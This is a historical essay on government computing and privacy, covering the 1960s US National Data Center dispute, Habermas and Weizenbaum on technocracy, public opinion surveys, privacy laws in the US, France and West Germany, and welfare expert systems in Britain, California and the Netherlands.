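Most Chileans never heard of Project Cybersyn, but American newspapers gave wide and mostly hostile coverage to the National Data Center, a plan to combine the federal government's statistical records on computer tape. Its supporters wanted better figures for research and for planning President Lyndon Johnson's social programmes. The centre would not have made any decisions, but many people took it for the beginning of government by computer. The dispute helped bring about some of the first laws on what governments may do with computer records.

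### The request for a data centre

By the early 1960s American economists had computers that could analyse millions of records, but they had trouble getting the records. A Social Science Research Council committee, chaired by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles, spent three years asking federal agencies what records they held. According to *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013), the committee found more than 600 major sets of data in 20 agencies, on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 tapes. In April 1965 it asked the government to set up a national centre to preserve the most useful records and produce statistics from them for researchers.

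The Bureau of the Budget, which oversaw federal statistics, hired the economist Edgar Dunn to review the idea. Dunn thought the main problem was that agencies kept their records in incompatible forms, so nobody could connect them. For example, one agency might record who took a job training course and another what everybody earned. To learn whether the training raised wages, a researcher would have to match the two records for each person, because averages from the separate files could not show the connection.

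Dunn was more interested in making files compatible than in storing them all in one place, but he also suggested collecting 9,000 tapes at once, at a cost of about $260,000. *The Federal Data Center* (Chartrand, 1968) lists the tapes available, including 5,300 reels from the tax authorities and 1,900 of social security data. Dunn later explained that he had wanted to save tapes that agencies might destroy, and that somebody would then decide which were worth keeping, but his report had not made this clear. The report had also said that the Bureau could probably pay for the tapes from existing funds, so it would not need to ask Congress first. According to *A Study of the Movement for a National Statistical Data Center (1960-1967)* (Yorsz, 1976), this caused resentment when Congress found out.

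A third report, from a group under the economist Carl Kaysen, came out in October 1966, after Congress had held its hearings. It recommended a larger centre than Dunn's, one that would bring together all the government's large bodies of economic and social data.

### Why a statistical archive sounded like a file on every citizen

Cornelius Gallagher, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, had recently investigated the government's use of personality tests on job applicants. In July 1966 he held three days of hearings on the data centre. He was already frightened by how many records the government had, and appalled that they might be "neatly bundled together into one compact package". The writer Vance Packard told the committee that if Big Brother ever came to the United States, he might turn out to be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency". Such a bureaucrat could treat everyone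 alike, so the impartiality people hoped for from computers would not have reassured Packard.

The economists replied that they were proposing a statistical system, which was quite different from an intelligence system. A statistical system produces figures about groups, such as the average income of plumbers in Ohio, while an intelligence system produces information about a particular plumber. The two differ in their output, but the same information can go into both. Ruggles had to explain to the committee that the centre could not remove people's names or numbers from its files, because it would need them to match one agency's records with another's. Several congressmen considered a tape that held a man's tax return and social security record under his own number to be a file on him, whatever its owners meant to do with it.

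Even a computer that released only averages could reveal facts about individuals. Suppose a town has five doctors. A user asks for their average income and gets $20,000, so the five earn $100,000 in total. He then asks for the average income of the four doctors under 60 and gets $18,000, or $72,000 in total. The oldest doctor must therefore earn $28,000. Two computer experts, Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation and Burton Squires of the University of Illinois, told the committee that designers could program a computer to detect such a series of questions. They also said that a clever programmer with access to the machine and enough time could get past any protection.

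Neither Ruggles nor Dunn had written much about privacy. Raymond Bowman, the Budget Bureau official responsible for statistics, apologised to the committee and said everyone involved had assumed "it really didn't have to be discussed". The assumption was reasonable for people who worked with the Census Bureau, which had an excellent record of keeping people's answers confidential. But as Yorsz points out, the congressmen were also thinking of the tax authorities, whose record was terrible.

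Some witnesses worried about how the government would judge people as well as what it would know. Charles Reich, a law professor at Yale, often had to fill in evaluation forms for students looking for jobs. An employer who read a bad evaluation could ring him to ask what he meant, and the student might get a chance to answer it. In a central file, the evaluation would still be there ten years later, and people would tend to believe it because it came from a computer. A man with a few speeding tickets might also appear in the file as someone with a criminal record, with no explanation of the charges.

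The congressmen had also read a magazine article in which John Macy, the chairman of the Civil Service Commission, proudly described a computer that marked examination papers and searched personnel records for the best people to fill a post. Such a search is attractive because it considers people the manager has never met, but the committee saw it as a step towards treating people as machines.

### How the proposal ended

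The press was almost uniformly hostile. The New York Times wrote of an Orwellian nightmare, and Time reported that some congressmen regarded the centre as a "computerized fact vampire". The Wall Street Journal did not expect many officials to abuse the centre, but argued that a free people should rely on laws instead of officials' good intentions. Letters of protest went to Congress, the Budget Bureau and the president, including one from a nun in Michigan who called the project a "Computer dossier data bank". Dunn wrote in a memorandum that he did not have "the foggiest idea" what had started the controversy.

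In 1967 the Bureau retreated, promising that the centre would hold only summaries and samples, so most people would not be in it. That November the law professor Arthur Miller argued in The Atlantic that even this would not be safe. Ius Mentis' *Pamflet tegen de bewaarplicht, uit 1967(!)* (2008) reprints a passage in which he predicted that computers would soon wipe out any sharp line between statistical and intelligence systems, and that the most innocent centre could provide a "foot in the door". In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the centre until experts had worked out how to protect privacy. By 1970 officials had stopped working on it.

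Public opposition did far more to stop the National Data Center than to stop OGAS, PPBS or Cybersyn. But the proposal also had weak support inside the government. Morris Hansen, the chief statistician at the Census Bureau, thought that matching huge files would be expensive and mostly unnecessary. Yorsz, who interviewed many of the people involved, considers the idea dead by the autumn of 1966 and describes Bowman as uninterested in it. Kraus, who used the Bureau's papers, shows that Bowman was still drafting a bill for the centre in late 1967, though nobody ever introduced it. Yorsz's date is therefore probably too early.

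The defeat did not reduce how much information the government held. A Senate survey that began in 1966 found more than three billion records about individuals in federal agencies. Congress had mainly kept those records inconvenient to use. Yorsz calls the bureaucracy one of the best safeguards of privacy, because anyone assembling a profile of a person had to go from office to office. This protection was fragile, since agencies could exchange tapes without building a centre.

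### Habermas on political choices presented as technical ones

Kaysen wrote in 1967 that his group had taken on what they thought was a "totally unglamorous task" and had not expected it to be controversial. They saw a problem of storage and access, where Gallagher saw a question about how much a government should know. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was then developing a theory about this kind of misunderstanding. His essay "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" (1968) deals with modern states in general, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

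1. Governments face technical questions, about the best means to a goal, and practical questions, about which goals and rules people should live by.
2. Experts can answer technical questions, but only free public discussion can give a legitimate answer to practical ones.
3. Technocracy treats practical questions as if they were technical.
4. Technocracy therefore takes questions away from the public that only the public can legitimately answer, and makes political choices look like necessities.

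Suppose a transport ministry announces that a town needs a motorway because traffic will double in ten years. Even if the forecast is accurate, the motorway is necessary only if the town wants drivers to travel as fast as they do now. It might prefer to keep the houses in the motorway's path and put up with slower journeys. If a resident says so, an engineer could easily mistake her preference for an error about traffic.

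Habermas was partly answering the sociologist Helmut Schelsky, who had argued in 1961 that modern politicians increasingly have to do whatever technical circumstances require. Habermas thought that no country had put technocracy into practice, and that the idea mattered because it helped governments justify themselves. Western governments had taken responsibility for keeping their economies growing and preventing crises. If voters came to see this as a job for specialists, politicians would not have to defend their goals.

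Habermas argues convincingly that a calculation can hide the goal behind it, and Wildavsky had made a similar complaint about American budget analysts. Habermas's second premise is harder to accept, because public discussion often ends without agreement, and people with time, education and confidence tend to dominate it. He wanted experts, politicians and the public to keep correcting one another, but a government still has to act when they disagree, and it needs a vote or some other procedure to reach a decision. His argument also leaves more room for computers than it may appear to. A published model that shows what a town would gain and lose under two different goals could give residents more to discuss. Habermas's objection would apply if a ministry chose the goal itself and announced only the result.

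### Weizenbaum's objection and McCarthy's reply

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised an objection that would hold even if everyone agreed on the goal. In 1966 he had published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. If someone typed that she was unhappy, it might ask whether coming there would help her not to be unhappy. The program understood nothing, but Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Some psychiatrists hoped such programs could eventually treat several hundred patients an hour.

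This reaction alarmed Weizenbaum, and it became the starting point of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He thought computers might become highly intelligent, but that their intelligence would always be foreign to human concerns. His argument about decisions can be put like this:

1. Some decisions, such as a judge's sentence or a psychiatrist's treatment of a patient, require wisdom and an understanding of other people.
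2. People get this understanding from living a human life, with a body, a childhood, and the experience of love and loss.
3. A computer has no such life, so it would have to reach its decisions on some other basis.
4. Nobody should have to accept that basis for decisions of this kind, even when the decision is correct.
5. We therefore ought not to give such decisions to computers, even if computers can make them.

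Weizenbaum admitted that a computer could produce a court judgment, and that the judgment might sometimes be right. But the computer would always reach it "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He therefore thought that the limits on computers were ethical, and that no test of the machines' abilities could find them.

Weizenbaum was also concerned about responsibility. Many large programs were the work of dozens of people over several years, and nobody understood them as a whole any longer. Officials who relied on such a program could not explain its results and could hardly risk changing it. He described how, during the secret American bombing of Cambodia, the Pentagon's computers converted true reports of air strikes into false ones. Senior officials cleared to read the secret printouts believed them. People had chosen to lie, but the computer made the lie more convincing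 and made it harder to tell who was responsible.

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and directed a laboratory for it at Stanford University, had provoked part of this argument by asking Weizenbaum in a debate what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum called the question "a monstrous obscenity". In a review titled "An Unreasonable Book" (1976), McCarthy called Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent. He wrote that using a computer program as a psychotherapist would be moral if it cured people, though he did not think computer science was good enough yet. He also feared that officials could use a word as vague as "obscene" to stop any research they disliked.

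McCarthy's test is attractive for medicine. If a program cured depressed people who could not otherwise get treatment, it would seem cruel to withhold it just because the program had never felt sad itself. The test is harder to apply to a judge. A patient and her doctor can usually agree on whether she is better, but people disagree about how long a burglar should spend in prison, so a court cannot easily check whether a sentence has worked.

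Weizenbaum's fourth premise is also open to doubt. Defendants already have to accept verdicts from juries that give no reasons, and a juror may be swayed by something irrelevant, such as the defendant's haircut. Weizenbaum could answer that jurors are at least people who might one day be tried themselves, but that may not comfort someone they have wrongly convicted.

McCarthy had some reason to complain that the book was hard to pin down. Weizenbaum wrote that because we have no way of making computers wise now, we ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom, which suggests that a better computer could be given those tasks. But he also claimed that no human being should accept a machine's grounds, which suggests that even a better computer should not be. On either reading, his argument does not apply to much of government. Working out a pension from a record of contributions takes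 little wisdom, and Weizenbaum gave no strong reason why a clerk should do it.

### What the surveys measured

Philosophers and congressmen objected to computers, but they could not show how many people agreed with them. The earliest of the major surveys was by Robert Lee, a researcher at IBM, who surveyed about 3,000 American adults in 1963 and published the results in 1970. Lee found two largely independent sets of beliefs. One was that computers were useful tools for science, industry and space travel, and the other was that they were awesome thinking machines that could make people feel inferior. Someone could easily hold both views, so dividing the public into supporters and opponents would be misleading.

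Later surveys asked more about privacy and about the feeling of becoming a number. In 1971 Time magazine and the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) interviewed about 1,000 American adults by telephone. The Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972) describes a survey of 1,030 Canadians conducted for their government in June 1971. An American magazine repeated some of the AFIPS questions in 1975, and Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) gives the results. In late 1978 the pollster Louis Harris interviewed about 1,500 American adults for an insurance company, and The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* (1980) reported the findings.

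| Survey | Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AFIPS and Time, 1971 | Computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number | 54% |
| AFIPS and Time, 1971 | Computers are a real threat to privacy | 38% |
| Canada, 1971 | Computers make you think individuals are just becoming numbers | 62% |
| Canada, 1971 | Computers threaten our personal privacy | 37% |
| Creative Computing, 1975 (adults) | Computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number | 37% |
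| Harris, 1978 | Computers have improved the quality of life | 60% |
| Harris, 1978 | Computers are a threat to privacy | just over 50% |

The Canadian survey is the most informative about government. The researchers found no strong feeling that a government computer service for the home would amount to Big Brother. Canadians seemed to trust their government's honesty and motives, and doubted only its efficiency. Two in five wanted the government to provide such a service, about as many as preferred private companies. People worried much more about unemployment, which 70 per cent expected computers to cause, than about privacy. Thirty-five per cent thought computers could make some important decisions better than people, a sizeable minority in 1971, when most people knew computers mainly from their bills.

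Contact with computers did not necessarily make people more comfortable with them. The full tables, in an earlier volume of the Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1971), show that 65 per cent of people who dealt with computers or their printouts agreed that individuals were becoming numbers, compared with 51 per cent of people with no contact. About a fifth of those with no contact had no opinion, which explains part of the difference.

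The fall from 54 to 37 per cent in the American figures on dehumanisation may reflect who replied more than what Americans thought. Creative Computing, which called the fall "a rather positive shift in attitude", was a magazine for people interested in computers, and the 843 people who answered its questionnaire (Ahl, 1976, *The Best of Creative Computing Volume 1*) probably liked computers more than the general public did.

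The evidence that concern about privacy increased is stronger. In Harris polls, the share of Americans who saw computers as an actual threat to privacy rose from 38 per cent in 1974 to 54 per cent in 1978. In the 1978 survey, 80 per cent also believed that computers made it easier to obtain confidential information improperly. Yet most of the same people thought computers had made life better. Someone could be glad that her bank found her account in seconds and still worry that other people could get access to it.

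In 1983 the Australian researcher Perry Morrison compared a new survey with Lee's and suggested that attitudes to computers might have worsened. The Australians he surveyed were very concerned about losing jobs, being dehumanised and being controlled by computers. The comparison is weak evidence of a decline, because the surveys were conducted in different countries and twenty years apart. A rise in unemployment alone could have made Australians more anxious about machines.

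The surveys show mixed feelings from the beginning, and worry about privacy clearly increased in the late 1970s. They do not show that the public once trusted government by computer and then stopped, because none of them tracked over time whether people thought a computer should be allowed to decide a court case or a claim for benefits.

### American law: the right to see a record

In 1972 Elliot Richardson, the American secretary of health, education and welfare, set up a committee on computer records about people. Its members included Weizenbaum and Arthur Miller, along with state politicians, businessmen and officials who ran large data systems. Most of them did not think the matter urgent until they had heard from more than 100 witnesses. The committee concluded that computers were making it "much easier for record-keeping systems to affect people" than for people to affect the systems.

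In *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), an HEW committee proposed a code with five principles. No organisation should keep a secret system of personal records. People should be able to find out what a record about them contains and how it is used. They should be able to correct it, and to stop an organisation from using their information for a new purpose without their consent. Organisations should make sure that their data are reliable enough for the intended use and take precautions against misuse. The committee wanted criminal penalties for breaking the code. It also opposed a single identity number for all purposes, because this would make it much easier to link files.

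Congress adopted much of this for federal agencies in the Privacy Act of 1974, passed a few months after the Watergate scandal forced President Richard Nixon to resign. An agency that asked for personal information had to name its legal authority, explain how it would use the answers, and say whether people had to give them. According to Creative Computing (1976), people could also inspect their records, get copies and have mistakes corrected.

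The Act helped with the problem Reich had raised, of old evaluations that people could not answer, but it did less to stop agencies from linking files. Agencies could still share information for a "routine use" compatible with their purpose in collecting it, and they interpreted this broadly. In 1977 the welfare department began comparing lists of people on welfare with the federal payroll to look for fraud, which was close to what critics of the data centre had feared. The Act also left most private companies alone. Holt argues in *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?* that Congress was so worried about government files that it allowed businesses to become the main keepers of Americans' data. This seems a fair criticism of the law, though companies would have wanted the data even if Congress had approved the centre.

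The Act did not prevent an agency from letting a computer make decisions based on its records, as long as the records were accurate and the agency followed the rules about them.

### France's limit on automated decisions

In France, Le Monde published an article by Philippe Boucher on 21 March 1974 headlined "Safari, or the hunt for the French". SAFARI was a project of the national statistical institute to link government files using each French person's identity number. Statisticians had started it, as they had the American data centre. But Boucher also reported that the Interior Ministry, which ran the police, was bringing its own files together on a powerful new computer and wanted access to other ministries' records. The prime minister, Pierre Messmer, quickly forbade ministries to link their files until there were rules for it, and the government appointed a commission to propose some.

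The result was the law of 6 January 1978 on computing, files and liberties, which created an independent authority, the CNIL, to supervise computer files. Under the law, courts could not base a decision that involved assessing human behaviour even partly on an automated profile of someone's personality. Government offices and private companies could use such a profile in these decisions, but not as the only basis.

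Under the 1978 law, a government office could not reject a job applicant solely because a program classed him as unreliable, but an official could consider that classification along with his references. The law did not specify how much of her own judgment the official had to add. If she agreed with the program every time, it would be difficult to prove that she had not made up her own mind. The limit did not apply when a computer calculated a tax bill from declared income, because that involved no assessment of behaviour.

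The law's rule for courts was close to Weizenbaum's conclusion, because it applied whether or not the profile was accurate. For everyone else, the law relied on human involvement, as current European law still does. The law also gave people a right to know and challenge the reasoning behind automated processing when someone used the results against them. This protected people more than the American right to correct a record, because a program can reach an unfair result even when all its facts are true.

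### The West German census

The West German government planned a census for 27 April 1983. All the parties in parliament had voted for it, and most of the questions were about ordinary matters like housing, work and travel. But the law allowed local authorities to use the answers to correct their registers of residents, and other offices to receive some of the data. A person who had registered at one address but lived at another might get into trouble for answering honestly, and could be fined for refusing to answer.

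Hundreds of local groups called for a boycott of the 1983 West German census. West Germans had particular reasons to be suspicious. The Nazi government had used population records to find Jews, and in the 1970s the police had searched for left-wing terrorists by using computers to compare files on large numbers of innocent people. The approach of 1984 also reminded people of Orwell's novel. More than a thousand people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which suspended the census two weeks before it was due to start.

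In its ruling of 15 December 1983, the court recognised a right to "informational self-determination", meaning that people may in principle decide who uses their personal data and for what. It reasoned in part that someone who suspects the authorities of recording who goes to political meetings may stay at home, which harms democratic society as well as him. The court also held that no data is harmless any longer under automated processing. An address reveals little by itself, but a computer can combine it with other records to reveal a great deal.

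The court allowed limits on the right. It accepted that the state needs statistics, upheld most of the census questions, and let the government make people answer them. It struck down the provisions that let officials use the answers for administration. Dunn and Ruggles had also defended separating statistics from decisions about individuals, but they had expected the public to rely on the statisticians' traditions for this. The German court required the separation by law, along with safeguards such as removing names early. The government rewrote the census law to comply and held the census in May 1987, when it faced another boycott.

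## 1980–2002: Expert systems that decided welfare claims

While West Germans argued about their census, researchers in Britain and the Netherlands tried to make computers work out what a person was legally entitled to. Welfare offices already used computers, but mainly to keep records and print letters. An expert system would also apply the benefit's rules, so the result would not depend on which clerk handled the claim.

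Deciding welfare claims looked much easier for a computer than planning an economy, because it required no forecasts and parliament had already settled the aim of each benefit, at least on paper. The difficulties came from the wording of the law and from the offices that had to apply it.

### Turning a statute into rules

The best-known demonstration dealt with citizenship. In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic in two months, without expert legal help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the result, about 500 rules for Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of logical statements. Robert Kowalski, who led the Imperial group, was the main champion of this style of programming. The team chose the Act partly because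 it was new and court rulings had not yet complicated it.

Each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. The Act's first clause covers people born in the United Kingdom since it took effect on 1 January 1983, and makes them citizens if a parent was a citizen or had settled in the country. Slightly simplified, it becomes three rules:

- Someone is a citizen from birth IF the birth was in the United Kingdom AND the date was 1 January 1983 or later AND the child had a qualifying parent on that date.
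- A child has a qualifying parent on a date IF either parent is a British citizen on that date.
- A child has a qualifying parent on a date IF either parent is settled in the United Kingdom on that date.

The program works backwards from the conclusion, looking for facts that would prove it. In the team's example, a user asks on 16 January 1984 whether a boy called Peter is a citizen.

1. The program finds the first rule above. It asks for Peter's date of birth, which is 3 May 1983, and whether the birth was in the United Kingdom, which it was.
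2. It compares the date with 1 January 1983 without asking anybody.
3. It needs a qualifying parent, so it asks for the name of Peter's father. The user types "William".
4. William was born in 1952, so the first clause cannot make him a citizen. The program tries other routes and reaches a rule for people with rights under the old law. It asks whether William was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies on 31 December 1982, and whether he then had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971. He did, so he qualifies.
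5. It checks that Peter has not renounced or lost his citizenship, and reports that he is a citizen under the first clause.

The user can interrupt to ask why the program needs a fact, and it displays the rule it is trying to satisfy. At the end, she can ask how it reached its answer. These explanations were a large part of the appeal, since a rejected applicant could see which condition she had failed. But whether William has the right of abode is itself a question of law, and a user who can answer it confidently may not need much help with Peter. Sergot and colleagues suggested referring such questions to a human expert or to a second program containing the 1971 Act.

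The translation took a lot of trial and error. A late section of the Act says that a man counts as the father only of his legitimate children, and another lets parents make a child legitimate by marrying after the birth. The rules therefore had to state that a man was a child's father on a particular date, which meant changing every rule that mentioned a parent.

Abandoned babies caused a subtler problem. Prolog normally treats whatever it cannot prove as false. This is sensible for most exceptions, because if nobody can show that a man has renounced his citizenship, he presumably hasn't. But the Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom has a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. A straightforward translation into Prolog would search for a qualifying parent, find none because nobody knows who the parents are, conclude that the baby has none, and refuse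 citizenship, which is the opposite of what Parliament intended. The team therefore had the program ask about the parents' status only after someone had identified both parents. A human reader of the Act would be unlikely to make this mistake, but the program avoided it only because the team thought of the case in advance.

Sergot and colleagues left matters of judgement to people. Where the Act requires "good character", the program can return the answer that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, leaving the user to decide whether he is. The Act also lets the minister extend one time limit from twelve months to six years if he thinks fit. The team wrote a separate rule that applies only when the minister has already granted the extension.

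### Britain's benefit computers

In March 1982 a British minister told Parliament about an experimental microcomputer that members of the public would use themselves to find out which welfare benefits they might be entitled to. The University of Surrey had designed the original version, according to Hansard (1982), the official record of parliamentary debates. The social security department planned to try it in a few places from about July, at a cost of roughly £80,000 plus staff time.

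This machine would have given claimants some power, which few other projects of the period did, although it would not have decided anything. A woman who had used it could have gone to the benefit office knowing what to ask for and disputed a refusal with some idea of the rules.

A larger project followed under the Alvey programme, a government research scheme to strengthen British computing. The computer companies ICL and Logica worked with Imperial College and the universities of Lancaster and Surrey. They planned one system to help clerks assess claims for Supplementary Benefit, the payment for people whose resources did not meet their needs, and another to advise claimants. A minister told Parliament that the department did not yet use expert systems widely but was taking part in the Alvey work (Hansard, 1985).

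The Imperial group also wrote its own Supplementary Benefit program, described by Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues in *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*. The law filled some 600 pages, and the clerks, who had no legal training, worked from an official manual of about the same length. Two people new to the work produced 450 rules in around two months. They estimated that these covered 90 per cent of the law on who was entitled to the benefit, though they had no lawyer to tell them what they had missed.

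### Where someone has to interpret

People who claimed Supplementary Benefit normally had to be available for work, but anyone "regularly and substantially engaged in caring for a severely disabled person" was exempt. A programmer can easily turn this exemption into an if-then rule, but the rule will still contain the vague words "regularly", "substantially" and "severely".

The clerks' manual said, roughly, that a person counted as "severely disabled" if he received a separate benefit called Attendance Allowance or met the conditions for certain attendance expenses. A clerk could settle the question by checking the person's benefit record. An adviser outside the department might not have access to that record, so Bench-Capon and colleagues thought that a program for clerks and a program for advisers should break the phrase down differently.

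"Substantially" is harder. Suppose a woman looks after her disabled father four evenings a week and all day on Sunday. If the program leaves the clerk to judge whether this is substantial, one clerk may say yes and another no, and the program will produce opposite decisions. If the designer replaces the word with "at least 30 hours a week", all the clerks will agree, but only because the designer has decided the matter for them. Parliament did not choose 30 hours, and the program gives the woman no way to argue that 26 hours of lifting a heavy man should be enough.

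This problem predates computers. The manual had already replaced "severely disabled" with a test that was easier to apply, and the department amended the manual separately from the law, so nobody could be sure that the two agreed. A clerk who thinks the manual is wrong about an unusual case can read the regulation instead, but a test built into a program is harder to set aside.

Even rules without vague words sometimes failed to produce an answer. Under one regulation, as the Imperial group formalised it, an instalment of a capital payment counted as capital if it kept the claimant's total capital at or below £3,000, and otherwise as income. A claimant with £2,000 might be due two instalments, of £500 and £600. Either could count as capital, but not both, because together they would take his total to £3,100. Neither the regulation nor the manual specified which to count first. Apparently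 the situation never arose in practice, but a program would have to handle it if it did.

Bench-Capon and colleagues also suggested a system that would look "over the shoulder" of the clerk. The clerk would assess the claim herself, and the program would point out any disagreement with its own conclusions. This would catch slips in arithmetic but leave the judgement to her. It would also save less time, which may explain why offices preferred programs that assessed claims themselves.

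Income Support replaced Supplementary Benefit in April 1988, so anyone who wanted a working system would have had to rewrite much of the old one.

### Leith's objection and the programmers' reply

Leith, the sharpest critic of these programs, started a doctorate on legal expert systems but lost faith in them. He first published his attack in 1986 and looks back on it in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010). The dispute reached The Guardian in 1987, where Kowalski defended his own work.

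Leith thinks the programmers assumed that law has a settled core of rules that a technician can copy down. In his view, a rule gets its meaning from an argument between two sides about particular facts, in front of a particular judge. He imagines two people in court, each waving a printout in his own favour. The barristers he and a colleague had interviewed valued knowledge of procedure more highly than knowledge of the rules. One who handled licensing cases said that courts had ruled on the meaning of every word of the statute. A program keeps applying one reading of a statute even as the courts change theirs.

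The Imperial group had partly answered this in advance. Sergot and colleagues said that they were not simulating legal reasoning, which they considered much harder, and wanted only to apply written rules mechanically to individual cases. Morris (2020) offers a better reply, arguing that most of the criticisms lose their force if people treat the program as one interpretation of the law rather than the correct one. A claimant could then dispute the program's reading as she would an official's. This seems right in principle, but it depends on the office telling her that other readings are possible, and a busy clerk is likely to treat whatever appears on the screen as the law. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, finds that some recent attempts to write legislation as code could strengthen legal protection, while others leave too little room to contest what a rule means.

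Leith's evidence comes mostly from the courts, and barristers tend to see the cases that nobody could settle. Many benefit claims depend on whether a person's income is above or below a limit, and these never reach a judge. His objection is strong when a program must interpret a word like "substantially", but weak when it only has to add up a week's wages. He also claims that supposedly working legal expert systems turn out, on inspection, to be unused or little better than checklists. But one program in the Netherlands was making a million decisions a year by the late 1990s. He may be right that such systems were little better than checklists, but a checklist can still determine whether a claimant can pay the rent.

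Leith quotes Kowalski's admission in 2001 that logic programming had failed to replace conventional programming languages, and treats it as settling the argument. That failure was certainly a defeat for some very large ambitions, but it has little bearing on welfare law, since programmers can write the same benefit rules in Java.

The whole Alvey programme spent about £200 million of public money and nearly as much from companies. Its director, Brian Oakley, blamed the government for not encouraging industry to turn the research into products. Leith blames the research, at least on the legal side, for not meeting any need lawyers had. Neither explanation involves claimants rejecting the systems.

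### MAGIC and the California contract

The most impressive results reported for a welfare expert system came from Merced County, California. In 1988 the county began looking for a way to cope with rising costs and a growing population. About a third of its caseworkers were leaving each year. It hired Andersen Consulting to help build MAGIC, a system that worked out whether applicants were eligible for aid and how much they should get.

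Government Technology's *Prodigal System*, which includes the account of Rita Kidd, MAGIC's project director, reports that the county's caseload rose by 63 per cent between 1990 and 1993 while its staff fell by 9 per cent. The number of cases per worker therefore rose by about 79 per cent. The time needed to decide eligibility fell from 30–45 days to four days or fewer.

Getting an answer in four days instead of six weeks is an enormous improvement for a family with no money. But the figures come from the person who ran the project, and they do not show how many of the quick decisions were correct. Kidd also said that the county had completely redesigned how its staff worked, so the software was probably not the only reason decisions became faster.

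California originally planned to let its counties choose between MAGIC and NAPAS, an older kind of system that the computer company Unisys and its partner had built in Napa County. By 1991, 27 counties with 40 per cent of the state's cases wanted MAGIC, and five with less than 20 per cent wanted NAPAS. Then the federal government, which was offering to pay 90 per cent of the roughly $700 million cost, said it would fund only one system for the whole state. California had a $14 billion deficit and could hardly refuse. The state stopped work in November 1991 to compare the two systems, and in 1993 it chose NAPAS.

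The choice looked bad because, according to a report by California's Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's social services department had relied on Unisys to help with the comparison. Unisys then received a $109 million contract without competition to install NAPAS in 14 counties, since the system ran on Unisys's proprietary software. John Healy, the department's interim head at the time, defended the decision. He said MAGIC was barely operational in 1992 and had missed some performance targets, and that he had intended to bring in newer technology for the larger counties later. A federal official involved in the funding also thought that welfare projects "shouldn't be on the bleeding edge".

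Healy has a point about timing, because Merced's figures run to 1993 and the state did not have most of them when it stopped to compare the systems. Federal agencies could not supply better evidence. GAO's *Welfare Programs* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the federal government had given states more than $950 million for welfare computers without measuring whether the computers reduced costs or mistakes.

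NAPAS did not become the single state system either. A 1995 state auditor's report showed it would never work on that scale, and the legislature let the counties form four groups with different systems. By 1996 the cost of the NAPAS version had reached $312 million, for less than 15 per cent of the state's cases. Kidd thought Merced's new ways of working had put people off as much as its technology had, and that "we looked too foreign". Federal funding rules and a supplier's influence seem to have mattered more. No account of the decision mentions what people on welfare in Merced thought of MAGIC.

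### Why Dutch towns ignored Tessec and then bought something similar

In the Netherlands, municipalities administer general assistance, the benefit of last resort. In the 1980s, Dutch researchers developed an expert system for it called Tessec, and several studies found that it could improve officials' decisions. Municipalities did not adopt it, and its developers stopped work on it. By the start of the 2000s, many municipalities were using a newer family of programs called the MR-systems, which did the same job in much the same way. One of these, MR-ABW, was in daily use in about 20 per cent of Dutch municipalities, according to Groothuis (2006), in *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands*.

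Svensson (2002) attributes the difference to a change in attitudes to legislation during the 1990s. A companion chapter, Svensson (2002), in *The Use of Legal Expert Systems in Administrative Decision Making*, lists the specific factors as the role of national regulation, the professional status of the officials, and closer scrutiny of welfare offices.

Suppose an official in 1985 sees herself as a kind of social worker and uses the rules as a starting point for helping a family. A program that follows every rule to the letter is a nuisance to her, even if it is more accurate than she is. Fifteen years later, inspectors check her files against the national rules. The same program protects her, because she can show that she asked every question and applied every article.

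This fits Theodore Porter's argument that officials turn to rules when outsiders stop trusting their judgement. As with the US Army Corps of Engineers, the pressure seems to have come more from other institutions than from the public. Cheaper computers and better software must also have helped, though it is hard to say how much. But if the programs were as similar as Svensson says, the early evaluations addressed a question that municipalities were not yet asking. Some of that testing also took place under laboratory conditions, so it could not show how officials would use such a program on a busy working day.

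### Groothuis's two audits

Marga Groothuis, a legal scholar at Leiden University, examined expert systems in daily use. Dutch administrative law had no special rules for automated decisions, so agencies could use the systems freely as long as the decisions met the ordinary requirements. These included the duty to give reasons, which obliges an authority to state the grounds for a decision in the decision itself. Groothuis turned the requirements into checklists and compared individual case files against them.

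Groothuis's first audit covered IHS, which the planning ministry had developed in the late 1980s to decide claims for housing assistance. IHS processed 75 per cent of application forms with no human involvement, and an official supplied some of the data for the rest. The program composed every letter, and nobody read them before they went out. Between July 1997 and July 1998 the ministry made 1,031,000 decisions on first applications, and she selected 200 of them at random.

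The second audit, first published in Groothuis and Svensson's *Expert system support and juridical quality* (2000), covered MR-ABW in a single municipality. An official answered the program's questions, and it drafted a report and a decision that she could change or print as they were. The audit examined a random sample of 30 of the 1,145 decisions the municipality made on first applications in 1999.

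| Errors | Housing assistance (200 decisions) | General assistance (30 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the decision | 0 | 8 |
| Wording, nearly always inadequate reasons | 16 | 12 |
| Procedure | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **21** | **25** |
| On tasks the system fully supported | 19 | 1 |
| On tasks it partly supported | 2 | 16 |
| On tasks it did not support | 0 | 8 |

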